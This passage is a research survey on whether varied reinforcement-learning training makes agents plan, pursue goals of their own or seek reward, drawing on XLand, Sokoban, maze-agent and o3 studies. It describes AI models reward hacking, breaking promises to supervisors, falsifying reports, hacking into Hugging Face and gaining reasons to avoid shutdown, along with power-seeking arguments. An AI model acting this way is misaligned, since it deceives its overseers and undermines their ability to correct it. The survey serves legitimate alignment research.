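so any liking for the sphere costs reward, and training should reduce it. More generally, if the preference conflicts with the goal in a fraction p of tasks, the average is 1 − pε. With ε at 0.2, the agent loses 0.1 per step if p is a half, but only 0.004 if p is 2%. The CoinRun result suggests that even a conflict this rare can sometimes be enough to change what an agent pursues.

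This makes strong forms of the obvious fixed preferences, such as a lasting desire for purple spheres, unlikely to survive training. It doesn't rule out a preference that affects the agent only when no action would help with its goal, or one that concerns something no goal mentions, because neither would reduce the agent's reward.

Two much more general aims fit every task: "do what the goal input specifies" and "get reward". In XLand they lead to the same actions, however many tasks the designers add, because the reward always matches the goal input. Training therefore can't favour one by rewarding it more than the other. Which one a network learns would depend on which is easier for it to represent and find.

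The 2021 agents never observed their reward, so the simpler description is that they follow the goal input. The question is more open for AdA, which does observe its reward, and the test with mismatched cubes would help settle it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applies a similar test to language models by changing what they believe their grader prefers.

A useful habit could also survive, because varied goals would keep reinforcing it. Stooke and colleagues report that agents often remove another player who is holding an object relevant to their goal, whatever that player intends to do with it. Keeping options open is a more worrying habit that might survive in the same way. XLand's goals can reverse any relation between objects, but none rewards the agent for being unable to act, and an agent that can still move and reach things is better able to achieve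 almost any goal.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) gives a mathematical argument for one form of this, avoiding shutdown. It starts with a goal for which shutdown is the best outcome in some new situation. Swapping the value of shutdown with the value of one of n states that the agent could keep returning to gives a new goal, under which the agent does better by staying active. There are n such swaps, so at least n out of every n + 1 of these goals favour avoiding shutdown, or 90% if n is 9.

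The argument assumes that the agent has a learned goal, that it acts optimally for that goal, and that the new situation shares no states with training. It also counts goals without accounting for which ones training is likely to produce, much like the counting that Belrose and Pope criticise. So it is a reason to worry about agents that already have goals of their own, but not evidence that XLand agents do.

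The XLand agents showed little sign of keeping their options open when they walked into the chasm, though caution about traps had never earned them reward in training. An agent trained in worlds with traps would probably learn to avoid them, but it might do so only as a means to whatever goal it had been given. To test whether avoiding traps had become a goal in itself, an experimenter could put the target inside a trap and give the agent nothing else to do in that episode. An agent that understood this and still stayed outside would be giving up reward to keep its options open.

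## What has been found inside trained agents

An agent that plans and an agent with a large enough stock of routines can behave identically. If someone stored a chess program's moves from a million positions in a table, the table would play those positions exactly like the program, without looking ahead. New positions would reveal the difference, because the table would have no moves for them. But a network's routines can also work in situations close to the ones it trained on, and it is often hard to judge how close a test is. Some researchers have therefore examined what happens inside a network as it acts.

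Each time a network chooses an action, it computes a large number of intermediate values called *activations*. To find out whether they contain some piece of information, such as which way the agent will turn, a researcher can train a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts it from the activations. A linear probe gives each possible answer k the score

wₖ · h

where h is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of weights learned from examples. For instance, suppose h is (0.2, 0.5), and the probe's weights are (1, −1) for "left" and (−1, 1) for "right". The scores are −0.3 and 0.3, so the probe predicts that the agent will turn right.

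A correct prediction doesn't show that the network uses this information. The researcher can test that by editing the activations. Adding the weights for "left" gives (1.2, −0.5), and the probe now predicts a left turn. If the agent also turns left, the edited activations influence its choice.

### What the XLand agent represented

Stooke and colleagues recorded the final XLand agent's activations over 30,000 episodes and fitted a two-dimensional map that places similar activations at the same point or at neighbouring points. They concluded that the network represented a property if an activation's place on the map predicted whether the property held with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy when the property holds and the accuracy when it doesn't. If an agent earned reward on 10% of steps, a rule that always answered "no reward" would be right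 90% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

By this standard, the network represented being in a rewarding state, although it never observed its reward. In XLand, an agent is in a rewarding state exactly when its goal is met, so the network may have represented only that its goal was met.

The designers had also encouraged this. They trained the network to judge whether its goal's conditions were met, which would have helped because the reward follows from those conditions by simple logic. A second estimate of future reward took the latest reward as an input, and an extra loss pulled this estimate and the agent's own closer together.

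The network represented the conditions in the option the agent was pursuing, but apparently not those in its other options. We would expect this focus from an agent working towards one outcome at a time, but also from a routine for satisfying one option. A two-dimensional map also shows little detail, so a probe might have found information about the other options that the map missed.

Stooke and colleagues also checked whether the agent's estimates of future reward were consistent. A goal of the form "A or B" should be worth at least as much as the better of its two options, because the agent can ignore the other. The estimates met this condition about 90% of the time for goals with more than one option. But training had penalised inconsistent estimates, so this result is weak evidence about what varied tasks produce by themselves.

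The analysis reads the agent's activations without editing them. A follow-up experiment could switch on the pattern for "rewarding state" while the agent was still shuffling cubes. If the agent then stopped shuffling them, the representation would be part of how it decides that it has finished.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The best evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) that learns the game from reward. It has no built-in planner, but it runs its layers several times before each action. It solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move, which looks like planning. But Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent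 Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that complicated rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether a box would leave it and in which direction, and whether the agent would step onto it and from where. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network had computed much of this information itself. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and in some examples the network replaced a blocked route with another. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, its plans became more accurate during the wait.

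Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They built 400 levels. In half of them, the agent itself could take a short route or a long one, and in the other half it could push a box along a short route or a long one. They added the probes' weights to the activations to make the network plan the long route. An edit counted as successful only if the agent went on to solve the level that way. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random probes:

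| Layer edited | Agent's own route: trained probe | Agent's own route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on hard levels instead of specially designed ones. Their probe for box movements was over 90% accurate up to 50 steps ahead, and editing the activations changed the agent's action as intended 49% of the time. A probe for the agent's own movements was also fairly accurate, but edits based on it worked only 7% of the time, so relying on a probe alone can be misleading.

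When the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed that, as an agent that steers towards an outcome should. The agent also sometimes paced in circles before acting. Its plan changed 60% faster while it paced than at other times, so it had apparently learned to pace to gain more time for planning.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the network builds a plan. The network's activations include many board-shaped grids. In some of these, called path channels, a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. The network's weights extend each route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. If two routes compete, the one with the stronger activation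 suppresses the other.

Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Guided by their account, the researchers also multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4. This let the agent, which had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, solve a 40-by-40 level.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that itself searches for outputs that score well on an internal objective. That seems roughly right, depending on how strictly one reads the definition. The network does compare routes and discard bad ones. However, the 2024 study looked for a value attached to each complete plan, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search by scoring whole plans. The later paper argues that the strength of a route's activation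 works somewhat like a value. This value ignores the route's length, even though training deducted 0.1 points per step. The network still tends to take short routes because they join up first.

This result is important for the argument that varied training produces search because the network learned its search procedure, whereas programmers wrote AlphaZero's. The 2024 study trained its network on 900,000 levels with different layouts but the same rules and goal. The network's design also helped, since the network repeats its computation and its grids match the board. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a standard image-processing network that plays Sokoban, and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

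### A maze agent with a movable target

The Sokoban studies mostly concern how an agent reaches its goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the goal itself. They studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with cheese somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

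Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 grids of activations tracked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced these 11 grids with ones recorded in other mazes, and checked whether the agent's preferred move changed at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. It changed in 40% of mazes when the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

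They could also redirect the agent by hand, though only partly. Raising one activation out of 32,768 often sent it towards the matching part of the maze, even when the real cheese was elsewhere. In small mazes with the cheese removed, editing one grid gave the agent an average probability of 0.65 per step of following the direct path to the chosen square, and editing all 11 grids raised this to 0.70. At 0.70 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step path without error only about 3% of the time. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also have been tracking the cheese.

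This somewhat resembles a messy version of Carlsmith's "goal slot". But the edit may change where the network represents the cheese as being, rather than what it pursues, just as moving a sign can send a person to the wrong shop without changing what they want.

The agent's choice between cheese and corner fits the separate-skills view better. Three distances in the maze predicted whether it would reach the cheese with 82% accuracy, compared with 71% for always guessing that it would. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which mattered even after controlling for path length. An agent planning a route should respond to the length of the path, but one that reacts to nearby cheese might well respond to cheese behind a wall.

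### Why a competent agent must contain a model of its world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design or training.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed rules, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the state completely and never acts at random. It receives goals such as "reach A and then B, or else reach C". The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

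Let P be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. By giving the agent different goals and recording its choices, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5, the error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent with a depth of 201, and also for an agent with a depth of 2,001 that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one. Succeeding at very long goals, even quite unreliably, therefore requires an accurate model.

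In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways, by pulling the lever ten times and having the door open at most r times, or by having it open more than r times in ten pulls. The two options start with different actions, so the agent's first move shows which one it has chosen. When r is 6, the better bet is "more than six", which wins 65% of the time. When r is 7, it is "at most seven", which wins 62% of the time. A perfect agent therefore switches bets between r = 6 and r = 7, which it would do only if the lever's true probability of opening the door were between about 0.65 and 0.74. Using more pulls narrows this range.

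Agents whose goals concern only the next state are an exception. Such an agent can pick the action most likely to work without estimating how likely it is to work, so an observer can't recover the probabilities from its choices.

The theorem's assumptions are strict, but the result seems fairly robust. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly or see only part of their environment, and does not require them to be as general.

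However, a world model can serve many different goals and doesn't determine which one an agent pursues. The theorem assumes that someone supplies the goal, so it fits the supplied-goals view at least as well as any other.

The theorem also does not show that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it. If a very large set of routines met the theorem's conditions, an observer could calculate the same probabilities from those routines. The theorem gives no figure for the XLand agents, because their goals had no ordered steps and they scored zero on some of the hand-made tasks.

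### What is missing for multitask agents

The Sokoban and maze agents each learned a single game and received no goal as an input, so training could build the goal into their weights. These studies can't show whether a network trained to pursue many goals would use one planning procedure for all of them or a separate one for each.

Grant and colleagues have made edits of this kind to robot policies that follow instructions. They recorded a policy's activations during one task, then inserted them while the policy ran in another scene with a different instruction. They report that the results help to explain the brittleness other researchers had found in such policies. In an experiment like this, the activations would encode something like a goal if the robot reached for the first task's object in its new position, and a movement if it reached for the object's old position.

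*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that methods like these assume goals are stored inside a network, where a probe can find them. It argues that goal-directed behaviour may instead emerge from an agent's interaction with its environment, and recommends studying it in simulations with several agents. This is a good reason not to treat a failure to find a goal as strong evidence that there is none, especially in a language model that runs inside a harness. The objection is weaker against the Sokoban results, where editing a plan changed what the agent did.

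A more direct test would be to colour the boxes and targets in Sokoban and train the DRC network to follow instructions such as "red boxes to blue targets". If the same path channels and weights built the routes for every instruction, and only the routes' endpoints changed, the network would have one planner for many supplied goals. The experimenter could then leave the instruction blank. If the network kept forming routes to the same colour of target across levels, and the agent followed them, that would be evidence that the agent had a goal of its own.

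## What larger and more varied training runs may produce

Reinforcement learning on many kinds of task is now central to how the leading laboratories train language models. If varied training produces general goal pursuit, or gives a network a goal of its own, that matters more in language models than in agents that stack cubes. But language models differ from the XLand agents in ways that affect which goals training is likely to favour.

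### From XLand to language models

The basic procedure is the same as for the XLand agents. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, describe environments such as copies of Airbnb, Excel and a Bloomberg terminal. The environments come with tasks and a *grader*, the program or model that scores each attempt.

Developers also filter tasks by difficulty, much as DeepMind did. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed on a task at least 2% or 3% of the time before training on it, and one person mentioned dropping tasks at a success rate of around 70%.

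The first tasks were in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check. Developers have since added office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, so $1 billion spent entirely on tasks would buy between 500,000 and 5 million. Each of the final XLand agents trained on about 3.4 million tasks. The language-model tasks vary much more, though, because they involve different software and kinds of work, whereas one generator made all of XLand's.

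An XLand agent started with random weights and had no information about how people train AI. A language model has already trained on a lot of text about tests, grading and machine learning, so it can reason about what a grader probably checks. XLand's reward also matched the agent's goal exactly, while a grader for a coding task may run only a few tests, which a program can sometimes pass without solving the problem. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that the most important quality of an environment is robustness against this kind of reward hacking.

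Reward hacking is different from reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a game-playing agent that steered a boat in circles to collect points. This was reward hacking because the designers didn't intend it, but the agent had no concept of reward to reason about. By contrast, a language model might decide not to cheat on a coding test because a grader would probably catch it. That model is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

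### How a rare strategy could take over

Meinke's *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to ask when reward-seeking would spread. In each attempt at a task, the language model either reasons about what will be rewarded or doesn't. Its expected reward in one environment is

R = p × s + (1 − p) × l

where p is the probability that it reasons about reward, s is its average score when it does, and l is its average score when it doesn't. Meinke calls l the *local skill*, because it comes from habits that may work only in that environment.

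Training can raise the reward by changing any of the three. If it follows the gradient, and all three have a learning rate of 1, the pushes on their log-odds are

- p(1 − p)(s − l) for the probability of reward-seeking
- p × s(1 − s) for the reward-seeking skill
- (1 − p) × l(1 − l) for the local skill

Suppose p is 0.001, s is 0.5 and l is 0.2. Reasoning about reward works much better, but the model hardly ever does it. The push towards reward-seeking is about 0.0003, while the push on the local skill is about 0.16, which is about 530 times stronger. The local skill will therefore catch up long before reward-seeking becomes common, and reward-seeking will then have no advantage.

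Now suppose there are 1,000 such environments. If reward-seeking transfers perfectly, so that learning it in one environment makes it equally more likely in all the others, the pushes toward it add up to 0.30. If local skills don't transfer at all, each still gets a push of 0.16, so reward-seeking gets nearly twice the push of any one local skill.

If we keep s at 0.5 and follow the equations until the local skill catches up, reward-seeking also takes over in the long run when there are more than about 900 environments. If p starts at 0.0001 instead, it takes about 9,000. Meinke calls this threshold the *critical diversity* and finds that it is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at first, following a roughly straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

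The same thing happens if the total amount of training stays fixed. With 1,000 environments, each gets a thousandth of the practice, so the push on each local skill falls from 0.16 to 0.00016, while the total push on reward-seeking stays at 0.0003. Reward-seeking spreads no faster in this case, but each local skill it competes with gets less practice.

Hubinger and colleagues expected varied tasks to favour search partly because search is compact. In Meinke's model, training favours a general strategy because it is practised on every task, even if it is no more compact than the alternatives.

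The result depends on several assumptions:

- Local skills transfer much less than reward-seeking does.
- Reasoning about reward starts with a higher score.
- Every attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, with nothing in between.
- Getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help when the model does think about it.
- Either approach could eventually reach a perfect score.
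- The model trains on all the environments at once, and the effects of transfer simply add up.

Meinke describes some of these assumptions as strong and unrealistic, but relaxing them wouldn't always make reward-seeking less likely. For instance, a model that reasons about its grader still needs to know how to program, so ordinary coding practice should raise s as well as l.

The assumption about transfer is the most fragile. In the example above, if practice in one environment improved the local skill in each of the others by 0.2% as much as it improved its own, the local skills would start with the stronger push however many environments there were. If p started at 1%, local skills would need to transfer about ten times as well for this to happen.

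Many useful skills transfer between tasks. One commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic probably helps in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that tasks should be similar enough to use common skills. Developers who follow this advice will choose tasks that break Meinke's assumption. But another interviewee found that mathematics tasks don't transfer as well to other abilities.

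It is also unclear how often reasoning about reward helps. It should help if the grader checks for something the instructions leave out, or if the agent can fool the grader. If the grader checks exactly what the instructions ask for, reasoning about reward may be wasted effort.

Meinke also simulated up to 10,000 varied environments, with more transfer between similar ones. Reward-seeking again became more likely as the number of environments grew, as long as it had an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills. Meinke suggests testing the theory on language models in which experimenters can set how large this advantage is and how common reward-seeking is at the start.

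### Tracking traits during training

In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, will favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The team went beyond a toy model by testing it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines, but an accurate account of how traits spread doesn't show which traits will have an advantage in a future run.

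The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, splits a change in a trait's average into two parts. Suppose a model gives answer A to a problem 20% of the time and answer B the rest of the time. An internal feature has a strength of 1 when the model gives A and 0 when it gives B, so its average strength is 0.20. After training, the model gives A 30% of the time and the feature's strength in A has risen to 1.2, so the average is 0.36. Of this increase, 0.10 is *selection*, because A became more common, and 0.06 is *transmission*, because the feature became stronger within A.

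*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied this equation to a language model learning to solve school mathematics problems, and found that it accurately described how the model's internal features changed. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether selection made it more or less common, but not with exactly how much. A trait can therefore spread without causing success. For example, if a model tends to check its work more carefully in attempts where it mentions a grader, training could make it mention graders more often even if mentioning them doesn't help it solve the problems.

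How a model behaves before training matters too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes trying to predict how a language model's behaviours would change during reinforcement learning. Knowing how common a behaviour was beforehand helped, but some behaviours became much more or less common during training. Predictions improved when the developers also considered how much the reward function favoured each behaviour. These are the two quantities that matter most in Meinke's model, p and the difference between s and l.

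### Reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3

As in XLand, a model that seeks reward will often behave just like one that does what its developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing the information the model has about its grader.

They fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that prefers single quotation marks in code and an OpenAI leadership that prefers double ones. For the other copy, these preferences are the other way round. Both copies then write some code, and the measure is

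grader gap = rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the leadership prefers them

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents don't describe how any AI system responds to these preferences, so the model can't copy a response from them. Two opposing authorities are necessary because, in early trials, models that learned what one authority wanted tended to infer that the others wanted it too.

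The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3, all from a single reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers formed six pairs from four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law). They fine-tuned each checkpoint 36 times, once for each combination of authority pair, coding-style feature (three) and version of the conflict (two), and tested the resulting models on 14 coding evaluations.

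On average, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly against each of the other authorities. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they weren't just more sensitive to the documents in general. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then do a task that it could complete only with that tool. The documents described a grader that rewarded either finishing the task at any cost or being honest, and a leadership that wanted the opposite. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise:

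| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at a similarly high rate before fine-tuning. Documents about a grader that rewards finishing therefore changed that rate little, while documents about a grader that rewards honesty changed it a great deal. The gap was also much larger for the late checkpoint in a second test, which involved falsifying reports.

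The researchers checked their method on two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks where cheating worked. On one coding feature, the average grader gap was 86 percentage points for the first model, compared with 33 for the version without this training. For the second model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The documents didn't include the ways these models had learned to cheat, so at least the first model seems to have learned something broader than those specific methods.

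The same paper reports some evidence from inside another model. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easier to exploit from harder ones, and does so more as training continues. Anthropic also suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the kind of edit that made the Sokoban studies persuasive, and the model then behaved differently and earned less reward.

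The o3 result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it expects a grader to reward, though this less clearly amounts to a goal of the model's own. In one example that the researchers picked out, a user asked for an odd number, but stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and a late checkpoint answered 4. It disregarded the user's instruction, as an agent with its own goal would, but it took its target from the prompt and would presumably have answered differently if the data had described another grader. The answer could reflect either a supplied goal that came from the wrong source or a lasting goal of pleasing whoever is grading. These interpretations differ mainly in what they predict when there is no grader to please.

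*2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* is Turner's later defence of the claim that agents don't learn to value reward itself. A commenter on the post thinks o3 wants to solve the task at all costs only in certain coding contexts, and doubts that it would seize control of its own reward if it could. Højmark and colleagues' measurements don't rule this out, because they mostly used short programming tasks. The researchers also treat reward-seeking as something that can vary between contexts.

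The study also compared checkpoints that differed in how much training they had, not in how varied it was, so it supports only part of the theory. Reward-seeking might have spread because the training environments were varied, or just because training lasted longer with graders that rewarded it.

### The attempt on Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the o3 result on Olmo 3, in which the effect did not appear. Olmo 3 is an open language model from Ai2, which published the model's data and intermediate checkpoints, so anyone can compare it before and after reinforcement learning.

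Olmo's training may have been too narrow. *OlmoRL / GRPO*, an unofficial summary, reports that it used about 100,000 prompts in four domains. If prompts in the same domain require similar skills, the number of really different environments could be far below the critical diversity. The range of tasks in o3's run is not public, so we can't tell whether it was above that threshold.

Olmo's graders may also have given it less reason to seek reward. When other researchers trained a small Olmo model on tasks that rewarded cheating, some versions learned to cheat and also behaved badly in unrelated tests (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). Olmo can evidently learn unwanted behaviour that generalises, at least if its environments reward cheating and researchers first give it information about how to cheat.

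A third possibility is that Olmo does seek reward, but the test missed it. Højmark and colleagues needed many rounds of adjustment to get reliable results, and warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor setup. After fine-tuning, a model might correctly answer direct questions about its grader but still not use that information when it writes code.

Olmo does become more aware of tests during reinforcement learning. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* measured how often the model remarks that it may be under evaluation. Such remarks were very rare in the original text-trained model. They became more common when Olmo trained on example answers, fell sharply when it trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again with reinforcement learning. In a larger Olmo model, roughly three more weeks of reinforcement learning about doubled their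 frequency. If vigji's result is right, a model can become more alert to tests without becoming more willing to side with a grader against everyone else.

Two days after vigji's post, Meinke wrote that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, citing as an example an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that particular act, so Meinke attributes it to a general pursuit of high scores. That explanation is plausible, but "convergently" suggests that different training runs reliably lead to the same result, and the only published comparison of checkpoints outside OpenAI that bears directly on this found no effect.

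Olmo would be a good subject for an experiment on variety because its training is public. Researchers could take one checkpoint and train copies on 10, 100 or 1,000 kinds of environment, with the same total compute. Half the copies would have accurate graders, and half would have graders they could sometimes fool. If the grader gap grew with variety only in the copies that could fool their graders, variety would be generalising whatever behaviour the graders rewarded, and better graders might be enough to prevent reward-seeking. If the gap grew in both groups, reasoning about reward would have to be useful even when the copies couldn't cheat.

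### Whether following instructions could win instead

Nothing in Meinke's equations is specific to reward. We could let p be the probability that the model works out what its user wants and tries to provide it, and s its score when it does. This strategy is about as general as reward-seeking. It is also far more common at the start of reinforcement learning, because developers first train language models on examples of helpful answers. If p is 0.1 instead of 0.001, and the other numbers in the example stay the same, this strategy would overtake local habits with roughly ten environments instead of 900.

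The more important contest is therefore between two general strategies. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, has analysed a toy model in which the push on each strategy is

probability of using it × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a model faithfully does what the user wants 20% of the time, does the same thing to please its grader 10% of the time, and fails the rest of the time. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.3. The push toward each strategy is its frequency times its reward above the average, which is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for faithful work and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for pleasing the grader. Both become more common at first, but the lead of faithful work grows. Geodesic proves that if training follows the exact gradient, whichever of two equally rewarded strategies starts more common always increases its lead. Real training uses random samples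 of attempts, so luck in the first few steps can also matter. In XLand, too, either "get reward" or "follow the goal input" could win just because it was more common at the start.

There is some evidence that desirable traits can spread across tasks in this way. OpenAI used reinforcement learning in realistic situations to reward models for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and the models improved on a range of other alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on one open model, including improvement in domains kept out of training. The effect was much weaker on other models, perhaps because the training data were not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve. A reward-seeker could also do well on many of these tests by working out which answers score well, so it would be useful to measure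 the grader gap before and after this kind of training.

### Starting models, flawed graders and longer tasks

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen motives that a model sometimes acts on. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* therefore argues that what a model tries during training deserves as much attention as the reward function. If a model never reasons about its grader, training can't reinforce that reasoning. But models will probably reason this way more often as they become more capable and train on more text about AI. In Meinke's model, p would then rise, and fewer environments would be enough.

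A model that starts out mostly working faithfully may still learn to cheat if its grader rewards cheating. Geodesic considers a model that can do 80% of its tasks properly but could cheat successfully on all of them, so faithful work earns 0.8 on average and cheating earns 1. Suppose the model works faithfully 60% of the time, cheats 1% of the time and otherwise fails. Its average reward is 0.49. The push toward each behavior, which is its frequency times how far its reward exceeds the average, is 0.186 for faithful work and 0.005 for cheating, so at first training mainly teaches the model to do its job. Once the model works faithfully 99% of the time and cheats 1% of the time, the average reward is 0.802. Faithful work now earns slightly less than average, so training makes it less common and cheating more common. Under these assumptions, cheating always becomes the dominant behavior with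 enough training.

Larger runs are therefore risky if they add training without fixing the graders. Developers could find the 20% of tasks where only cheating works and repair or remove them, which would take away the advantage of cheating. They could also stop training earlier.

Flawed graders don't necessarily produce a more general strategy, though. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, language models had to discover logical rules, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The grader checked only whether an answer classified the examples correctly. Models trained by reinforcement learning stopped looking for rules and listed the right label for each train. Here, reward favoured something close to a lookup table over general reasoning, much as the separate-skills view would predict.

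Practice on varied tasks may also have diminishing returns. In Banyan, agents that trained on highly varied tasks gained little from each new collection. If the same is true of language models, very varied training could leave local skills weak for a long time. In Meinke's model, that gives a general strategy more time to take over.

Task length could matter as much as variety. Barber and Denain found growing interest in longer tasks that involve many steps across several programs. Instructions for a week's work leave out far more than instructions for a ten-second task, and a grader that checks the final result will miss more of how the agent achieved it. The actions that score well would therefore differ more often from those that serve the user. Early gains in access, information or money would also have more time to help the agent, as in Ngo and colleagues' argument about resources.

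Longer tasks would also change what reward-seeking involves. In the comments on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher recalls that many people were less worried about o3's reasoning because they thought it cared only about its reward in the current episode. This is somewhat reassuring if an episode lasts a few minutes, because an agent can't do much in that time. But an agent that wants a high score at the end of a month-long project has a month to influence its graders, and a reason to prevent anyone from shutting it down before it finishes.
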